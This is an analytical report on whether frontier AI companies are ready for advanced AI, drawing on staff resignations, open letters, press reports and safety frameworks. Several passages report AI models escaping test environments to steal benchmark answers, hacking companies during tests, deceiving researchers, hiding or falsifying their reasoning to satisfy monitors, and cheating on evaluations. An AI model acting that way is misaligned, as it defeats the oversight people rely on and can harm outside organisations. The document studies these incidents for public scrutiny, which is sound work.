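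Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Hubinger and Marks were describing an unsolved scientific problem, while Robinson was describing habits of care that other industries already have. They could both be right, because nuclear-style discipline might have kept a misbehaving model inside its test environment but wouldn't teach anyone how to give it the right goals.

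OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. Saunders had predicted much the same reply two years earlier. The measures address Robinson's point about the escape, but not his complaint that the company sprints from one launch to the next.

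Constantin notes that in the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of Astra after the model failed its safety tests. This is some evidence against that complaint, because a company that always put release first would not have shelved the launch, but one such decision doesn't show that the culture is healthy.

OpenAI had also just parted with three safety researchers, who it said had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left as the company's chief futurist in July, argued that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose secrets, but that OpenAI needed to say what kind of information was involved. He has a point, because leaking a product design is very different from showing a regulator evidence of danger. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's coverage of Robinson's resignation reported no connection to the dismissals.

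### Why people stay

When he left OpenAI, Brundage wrote that most people with the chance to work there should probably take it, and that jobs in safety and security were especially valuable. He thought important decisions were largely up to the company's staff because regulation settled so few of them, and that the habits staff formed early might last. His farewell message urged colleagues to speak up and said that people usually overestimate how much raising concerns will hurt them.

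This is consistent with thinking that OpenAI isn't ready, because one more careful employee could improve a company that isn't ready. Suppose a tester believes her company would miss a dangerous ability in 12% of its new models without her and 10% with her. She could reasonably call the company unready and still stay. But she would also have to consider whether her work makes executives confident enough to release models sooner, and whether she could do more good at a regulator or a university.

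Some current staff go further and defend the companies' basic strategy. In a blog post in September 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that researchers will need more powerful AI to make future AI safe. If he is right, stopping work on capabilities would also hold back safety research. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic add that stronger models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though the consequences can be more severe when they don't. Pachocki also thought that racing to build self-improving AI was risky, and he favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. His argument supports building stronger models at a more careful pace, but it doesn't imply that OpenAI is ready now.

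Another common argument for staying is that someone will build the technology anyway, so the most responsible company should do it first. Coxon described the thinking at Anthropic this way. It could be a good reason to work there if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and its lead gives it time to use that care. But employees of several competing companies can each believe this about their own employer, and at most one group can be right. Competition between the companies may also leave all of them less time to be careful.

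Coxon urged other researchers to demand different conditions rather than keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, argued that companies exaggerate how little choice their rivals leave them, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should slow down. Anthropic warns in its policy that a company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence. Irving's argument is strongest where a company can delay without losing much, as OpenAI apparently could when it shelved the new Astra.

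## Open letters and anonymous accounts

William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda signed an open letter in June 2024 with ten other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Two years later, more than a thousand people at competing AI companies signed another. The signatories did not say in either letter that their own employer was unready.

### A Right to Warn

The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wanted AI companies to let staff speak about risks. They asked the companies for four commitments:

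- not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with financial benefits they have already earned;
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to let staff raise concerns in public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

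The signatories accepted that staff should try the anonymous route first once a company had set up an adequate one.

The signatories argued that companies knew far more than outsiders about their models and the quality of their safeguards, had little duty to share this information, and had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They didn't think a company's own governance arrangements could change this. Their argument suggests doubt that companies' rules will hold under pressure, but they wrote only that companies "may be failing" to deal with the risks. A signatory could have thought OpenAI's safety work was good and still wanted a way to complain if it got worse.

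Of the seven people who gave their names, only Nanda was a current employee of a frontier company. All four current OpenAI staff signed anonymously, and the letter mentions fear of retaliation. It lists no job titles, so it gives little indication of how senior the signatories were. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

Platformer warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would probably be disappointed. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the newspaper story about the letter was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The criticism is fair, but the lack of detail is weak evidence either way, because people asking for permission to disclose things can't easily disclose them in the request.

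According to Engadget, OpenAI agreed in its reply that rigorous debate was crucial and said it would keep talking to governments and civil society. These steps would require much less of the company than any of the four commitments.

### What Pacing the Frontier asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test. The signatories wrote that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI's abilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They argued that society might need more time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacked the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

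Their only request was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Some news coverage made the open letter sound more drastic than it was. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI down. But Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause, only the ability to slow down later if necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

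Signatories therefore endorse three claims: the risk of losing control is real, people may need extra time, and nobody yet has a good way to get it. Signing doesn't commit them to the view that their own employer is unprepared. An engineer who thinks her company is the most careful in the industry but worries about its rivals could sign the same text as an engineer who thinks his own company is reckless.

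### Who signed each letter

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved the public list of signatories on launch day in a text file also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The table compares that list with the 2024 letter.

| | June 2024 letter | July 2026 letter, launch day |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed to | AI companies | US government |
| Signatories | 13 | 1,134 |
| Anonymous | 6 (46%) | 267 (24%) |
| OpenAI | 11, of whom 7 had left | 330 |
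| Google, including DeepMind | 2, of whom 1 had left | 191 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 533 |
| Meta | 0 | 62 |
| Others | 0 | 18 |

Most of the 18 others worked at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Nobody on the launch-day list gave xAI as their employer.

The 2026 signatories ranged from recruiters and salespeople to senior leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

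This official support made the letter much safer to sign than the one in 2024. Signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed shows little willingness to criticise the company. But the executives' signatures show that they too are concerned about the pace of AI, which is harder to learn from resignations.

About a third of Google's signatories on akrolsmir's list for the 2026 letter are anonymous, as are a quarter of Anthropic's and a sixth of OpenAI's. OpenAI's share is much lower than in 2024, when all of its current staff who signed hid their names, but the two letters asked for very different things. Google apparently hadn't endorsed the 2026 letter, which may be one reason its staff were more cautious.

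Nanda, Saunders and Daniel Ziegler signed both letters, and by 2026 Saunders and Ziegler were working at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and David Robinson also signed the second letter, Coxon six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic. Treating their signatures and their public statements as separate evidence would count the same people's views twice.

### Why the published counts differ

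The 2026 letter stayed open for new signatures, so the total depends on the date. It had 1,134 on launch day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the letter's website showed 1,171 the next day. Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026) reported 1,273 verified signatories on July 30, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 1,324 by August 2. Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 1,300" in September, so the letter seems to have gained most of its support within a week.

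On the first evening, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz published the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*: 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because the signatories include people from across Google, while the staff total appears to cover only DeepMind.

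These percentages aren't response rates, because nobody has published a list of who was asked. A person who didn't sign may have disagreed, missed the letter or signed two days later. Mowshowitz also thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people. Still, a tenth of a large company signing within a day is a lot, and it shows the concern goes well beyond a few people who resigned.

### How many signatories work on safety or security

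Of the 867 people who gave their names on launch day, 43 (5%) listed a job or team that was clearly about safety or security. Eighteen were at OpenAI, 13 at Meta, seven at Google and five at Anthropic. Including people who listed related work, such as evaluating models or studying what happens inside them, raises the total to about 53 (6%).

The true number must be higher, because many signatories gave only their employer or a vague title such as "Member of Technical Staff". Jan Leike, who used to lead OpenAI's Superalignment team, is listed only as "Anthropic", as is Marks. Xerxes Dotiwalla is listed only as "Google", though he says in a comment that he has devoted his career to AGI safety and alignment. Anthropic supplied nearly half the signatories but only five of the 43, which probably reflects its job titles more than the number of its signatories who work on safety.

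Only nine of the 43 signatories said they worked in security, six of them at Meta. The best known of the nine is Anthropic's Jason Clinton, who also contributed to RAND's study and the SL5 standard. Nine people are far too few to represent security staff across the industry. Signatories also weren't asked whether their companies could stop a thief.

### The reasons signatories gave

By the end of launch day, 70 signatories had added comments. The website stresses that these are personal views, and they vary a lot.

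Several safety staff thought their work was struggling to keep up. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months" and would eventually hit problems that needed more time. Micah Carroll, who works on preparing for misaligned models at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might fall behind, and thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Michael Tontchev, who leads work on a safety-testing platform at Meta, wrote that the controls people would need for superhuman AI were "not on track to be ready".

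These comments are much better evidence about readiness than the signatures. Perez describes a lack of time, and Tontchev describes a lack of technical and political solutions. But both discuss the industry as a whole, and neither says how his own company compares with the others.

Other signatories were less alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, but had seen it pressure companies to cut corners. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called deliberate pacing "heavy-handed" and thought the world might never need it. Danny Sawyer, a Google researcher, thought a badly designed attempt to slow AI down could do more harm than good, and signed because he wanted people to plan any slowdown carefully.

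Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team working on ways to oversee advanced AI, was fairly optimistic about the science. He thought oversight was tractable but needed more research and time. On this view, a company may be unready now mainly because it is moving too fast.

They also disagreed about politics. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the US to keep its lead and opposed slowing down while competitors kept going. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation immediately. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed with mixed feelings, because he did not trust governments with powerful technology and opposed regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to their own advantage. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines worried that many proposals for a pause would put AI in too few hands.

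Very few people criticised their own employer. Swante Scholz of Google came close, writing "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" that make a catastrophe more likely. Staff may have held back because the comments were public, or because the letter was about something else. Only about 6% of signatories commented, so the comments can't show which reasons were most common.

### Objections to the letter

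The most obvious objection is that American companies can't control China. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. The signatories had partly anticipated this by asking for an international effort, but they didn't explain how to get China to join or how to check that it complied. When several chief executives called for an actual slowdown in September, President Trump rejected it because he wanted to stay ahead of China, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China's government called the same proposals fearmongering.

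Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was blunter: "It is their company. They could just stop." That is a reasonable challenge to Amodei, who can delay a model, but less fair to a junior engineer, whose resignation might not delay anything. The executives give the familiar answer that they would lose ground to rivals.

Some critics suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. The Next Web points out that this is only an accusation. The companies' endorsement makes the accusation a bit more plausible, but a few hundred staff with no say in company strategy probably didn't all sign for that reason. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, complained on the day of the launch that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", although Meta's chief scientist had just signed.

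Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thought the letter was far too soft. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse but begin by praising the better commute. He also complained that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean either today's models breaking out of tests or future AI replacing humanity.

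Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, agreed that it was deliberately vague and thought this was worth doing to get more signatures. The vagueness may well have been good politics, but it also makes the letter less useful as evidence, because two people who signed the same sentence may have been worried about different things.

### The Axios report of November 2026

An anonymous account can be more direct than a letter that a thousand people have to agree on. On November 24, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. The article relies on "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates". They aren't all employees, and it attributes different claims to different groups:

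- **Company employees:** Multiple employees of frontier companies felt that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were.
- **Researchers and employees together:** People with direct knowledge of what releasing these models could mean feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.
- **People inside and outside the companies:** They described debates about whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.
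- **Unnamed researchers:** One said that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods. Others said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy monitors.
- **Sources in general:** The models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

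The last claim is the most alarming, but Mills doesn't say how many of the sources saw those tests and how many only heard about them. The unnamed researcher's warning about trickery is a prediction about future models, so it isn't evidence that current models have fooled the companies.

The article supports the claim that many staff don't think the companies can release the models safely as things stand. One version of the headline overstated this by describing the models as "too powerful to ever release".

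### Fix the models or stop training them

Some insiders believed researchers could solve the control problem, while others weren't convinced and wanted companies to stop training new models entirely. Mills doesn't say how many held each view.

Both groups could truthfully say their company isn't ready, but they want different things from it. People who think the problem is fixable might be satisfied with a few months' delay and a larger safety team. Those who want training to stop think the next model will be harder to control than this one, and that the company shouldn't build it until the science improves. Keeping the models internal would not fully satisfy either group, since an internal model can still escape or deceive employees.

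The charge that executives are out of touch is hard to assess without examples. Amodei signed the July letter, and he and Altman both supported a slowdown in September, so they clearly know the risks are serious in general. Their employees may mean something more specific, for example that executives underestimate how badly a particular model behaved in testing. They may also think executives understand the danger but aren't acting on it.

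An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and cited a recent delay in training a model.

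Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the idea of keeping powerful models in-house, and in it the company effectively concedes that an unreleased model can be dangerous. Neither company is quoted as denying that many of its staff are worried, and neither addresses the complaint about executives in its reply.

### Why "many employees" isn't a percentage

Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 16,000 staff on LinkedIn in July. If Axios had spoken to 25 people, all from these companies, they would have made up less than 0.2% of the workforce. The share of staff who hold the view could be much larger, because the sources also described their colleagues' opinions. But they may have been describing the same colleagues. Three people on one team who each say "most people I talk to are worried" could all be thinking of the same ten people.

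Like the employees who approached Gladstone, people who talk to reporters may be more worried than average. Mills had two dozen sources, so it's unlikely that one or two unhappy employees gave a false impression that a dispute exists, but the sources can't show how many people are on each side.

It isn't clear which employees the percentage should cover. An accountant at Anthropic may have heard that a new model is frightening but have no way to judge whether that's true. The most useful figure would be the share of staff who had tested the unreleased models and thought they were unsafe to release, but neither company has said how many people that is.

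## The reasons staff give, checked against company records

Outsiders can check many of the reasons that worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI give, even though they can't count how many employees are worried. Staff say that competition leaves too little time for testing, that safety teams lack resources, and that companies loosen rules that hinder them. They also say that companies run models internally with too few safeguards, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable models safe.

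### Competition and testing time

Staff repeatedly cite competition in resignation posts, testimony and open letters, including *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatories. Executives largely agree that it is a problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Competitive pressure clearly exists, but it is harder to establish how much safety work it has cut short.

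Testing time is a fairly direct way to check the reasons staff give. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models, compared with months previously. A GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that testers discovered some of that model's dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

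Testers described similar time pressure in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* in July 2026. Some said they had far less time before a release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a usage cap, so they can't make up for lost days by running more tests at once. The testers named in the article work outside the AI companies, so their accounts don't confirm what staff say about their own teams' schedules. They may also be understating the problem. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side".

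Testing can take less time without getting worse. Automated tests can do in hours what took people weeks, and a small update needs less checking than a new model. But testing has also become harder. Lawrence Chan said that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Many models also get very high marks on the older cybersecurity tests. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder test would require buying details of unpublished software flaws. These can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

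Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks a model's public release is no longer the most important time to prevent harm, because a misaligned model could already cause harm during training or internal tests. If so, an extra two weeks before launch would come too late to prevent that harm.

Companies could settle much of the argument by stating in every system card the date testers first got the final version of the model and the date it went on sale.

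Companies have also held back some releases. In spring 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, only to selected organisations. On September 28 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra at all (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and it was reportedly much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Customers would probably have paid well for that, so cancelling the model likely cost OpenAI revenue.

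The commercial cost of stopping the launch was limited, though, because OpenAI already had plenty of new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. The episode shows that bad test results can stop a launch at OpenAI, but not that testers have enough time to find less obvious problems.

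### The promised fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced the Superalignment team and promised to give it, over four years, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, just after the team's leaders resigned, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that. About half a dozen people who knew how the team worked told the magazine that executives had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips.

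Former members gave similar accounts under their own names. When he resigned, Jan Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power, and William Saunders told the Senate that its leaders had struggled to get resources. These accounts may not be independent of Fortune's, because the team was small and its members presumably discussed the problem with each other.

The promise was also ambiguous. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more. If OpenAI's computing power grew eightfold by 2027, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2.5% of the new total. "Over four years" could mean a fifth each year, or a fifth spread across all four years, which is about 5% a year. On the second reading, when OpenAI closed the team in May 2024, it could have argued that it still had three years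 to deliver most of the promised computing power.

No published figures appear to exist for what the team received, so outsiders can't calculate how far short OpenAI fell. But a named leader of the team, a witness under oath and several anonymous sources all describe a shortage, which makes this one of the better-supported complaints about a particular company.

More recent evidence points the other way. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety in August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. According to a reader's summary of a later essay by Amodei, posted under *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic has moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

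Neither account gives an amount. Amodei's statement in September that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks is equally vague, since the fraction could be 10% or 40%. Some of OpenAI's extra resources probably went to securing its own computers, which is useful but wouldn't have helped Leike's team with its research.

### Safety frameworks and the promise to pause

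Helen Toner told the Senate that internal guardrails are fragile when money is at stake. One way to check this is to compare successive versions of the companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a dangerous limit.

Anthropic's policy is the clearest example. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The commitment was never absolute, and in the October 2024 version Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

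The third version, which Anthropic published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause alone and separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Suppose a new model crosses a threshold in March and the recommended security won't be ready until September. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training stronger models for those six months. Under the current policy, its experts would write a Risk Report, and its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could then decide to continue. They would need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case for continuing relied heavily on the risk rivals were already creating.

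Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains Anthropic's argument that if it stopped alone, careless companies would set the pace. Anthropic hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to avoid losing recruits and customers. Amodei thinks this works better when Anthropic leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. He calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that anyone could build AI safely.

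The argument is reasonable, but most of it applied equally well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Rivals were unlikely to stop then either. The main difference is probably that models are now much closer to the thresholds, which makes the promise harder to keep. Staff who predicted that rules would weaken under pressure can fairly cite this case, along with the exception for sophisticated insiders that Anthropic made days before a release in 2025. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called such changes a "moving goalpost", and the institute wants Anthropic to reverse its change to the promise.

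A weaker policy doesn't necessarily lead to worse conduct. Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed training its next model, though apparently no rule required it to. But a written promise, unlike an executive's good intentions, would give staff something to cite when they object to a decision.

In April 2025, OpenAI had similarly written that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The statement drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The Future of Life Institute also objects that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's own Safety Advisory Group.

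Some revisions make the rules stricter. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI described its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack on their own. OpenAI introduced new requirements that depend on how risky a model seems. When OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to meet new laws, it kept internal practices that go beyond what those laws require. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment.

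The leading companies' frameworks therefore cover more risks than they used to, but commit the companies less firmly to stopping.

### Safeguards inside the companies

In 2024 an insider told Gladstone that a company had tested AI agents with no monitoring or controls. Missing safeguards inside a company matter more as AI does more of its research, which is the subject of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

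Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration of AI progress caused by AI itself. AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do more and better research. Whether this process speeds up or dies out depends partly on the returns to research effort, *r*. Roughly, *r* is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles.

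Once AI does all the research, more efficient software is like a bigger research team. If *r* is below 1, progress slows because new ideas become harder to find faster than the team grows. Progress stays steady if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if it is higher. Central estimates for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, though they are very uncertain. If *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed the research, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Companies would then make a year of progress at today's pace in about five weeks, and safety staff would have those five weeks to test and secure the results.

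Several things could get in the way of an explosion, including a shortage of computing power for experiments and training runs that take months. Chan and colleagues don't think AI contributes enough to research yet to cause one, but they think newer systems are probably approaching that level. They cite Anthropic's figures, in which the share of the company's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. As people do less of the work, they may lose the chance to notice problems and the skill to fix them.

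The paper has 22 authors, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. It includes the sentence "Relative to the stakes, we are not sufficiently prepared." In context, "we" seems to mean society, especially governments, so this is not an admission about either company in particular.

Alan Chan was more critical of the companies at a press briefing the day after the paper came out. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes him as saying that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents, but didn't say which. The main text of the paper makes no such claim. Chan and Sam Manning, the co-author who spoke alongside him, work at GovAI, so they were describing companies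 they don't work for.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted part of this. Gioino reports that OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and that its monitoring didn't pick up what its agents were doing. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at about 1,200, all supposed to be working separately. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the safety monitoring it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during tests.

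Testers can have a good reason to switch off some safeguards. To find out how much damage a model could do, they have to see what it does when nothing makes it refuse. But this is only sensible if the model can't get out of the test environment and someone is watching it closely.

These admissions are strong evidence because the companies had good reason not to make them. But they cover particular tests and don't show how often staff use powerful models without safeguards in everyday work.

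After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI cut off tools that could reach the internet and checked each research workload before letting it resume. It also began requiring stronger isolation and tighter network limits for programs that run model-written code. In late September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months, Gioino reports. If that escape happened after the new controls were in place, the controls weren't enough to prevent it.

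Outsiders may soon be able to check more of the reasons staff give. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent but have roughly the same access as employees. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation before internal deployment, because current reporting laws either don't cover internal research properly or don't specify what companies must report.

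### Missing methods

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic both said that researchers lack a reliable way to align very capable AI. The companies dispute this less than any other complaint, and they concede in their 2026 publications that today's methods are imperfect.

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on the day it confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says nobody can fully meet that standard yet, because each new level of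 ability makes models complex in new ways.

Pachocki and Clark's paper with Chan also describes reliable oversight of AI by other AI systems as an unsolved problem. Companies increasingly need AI's help with oversight because people can't read everything that thousands of agents do.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The count is evidence that the methods fail in practice, but it can't be used to rank companies because it depends on how hard a company looks and how much it publishes. A careless company could easily report none. The count also doesn't include the total number of tasks, and 19 cases in ten million tasks would be far less worrying than 19 in ten thousand, though a single case could be severe enough to matter more than either rate.

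Imperfect methods can still be useful. For example, OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra's deception. The main disagreement is about how long it will take to develop methods good enough for much more capable models. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce them.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that getting the risk very low would take many years, and that taking that long would probably require an agreement with China. He was writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. If Lifland is right, the companies are much further from ready than their executives suggest, and releasing slightly later would make little difference.

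### Pauses in training

In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute wrote that no AI company had committed to slowing down first. Companies said they would pause only if several well-resourced rivals, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have slowed some of their own work without such a deal.

OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training, and called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies' temporary slowdowns were a good first step. But he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions, and said companies still seemed to lack serious controls to prevent such incidents.

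Anthropic says no incident forced it to delay pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and Anthropic put it off by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage StanislavKrym quotes in full, Amodei said Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". He said the main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights.

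That is close to an official statement that Anthropic wasn't ready in November for the model it planned to build next, and Anthropic decided to wait. It also supports what staff had said about alignment and theft.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic is delaying one training run while its researchers continue their other work.

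The group expected a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It estimated that if Anthropic kept this up while AI progress accelerated, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this isn't independent confirmation. The wait has a larger effect than the training delay, presumably because it would apply to every new model and each delay would hold up the next model.

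These estimates measure how much later dangerous AI would arrive, which is only part of what matters for readiness. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment. The delay could be worth far more than two or three days if its security staff use it to close a gap before the next model's weights exist, or almost nothing if they don't. To judge its value, outsiders would need to know what the teams fixed by January.

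One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could check this fairly easily from the company's computing schedule.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index grades nine companies on their overall safety record. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities and how it protects whistleblowers. They gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best, with optional explanations. The institute converted the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A and 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each of six areas, and then averaged those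 six results to get the company's overall score.

These are the results for the five largest American developers:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
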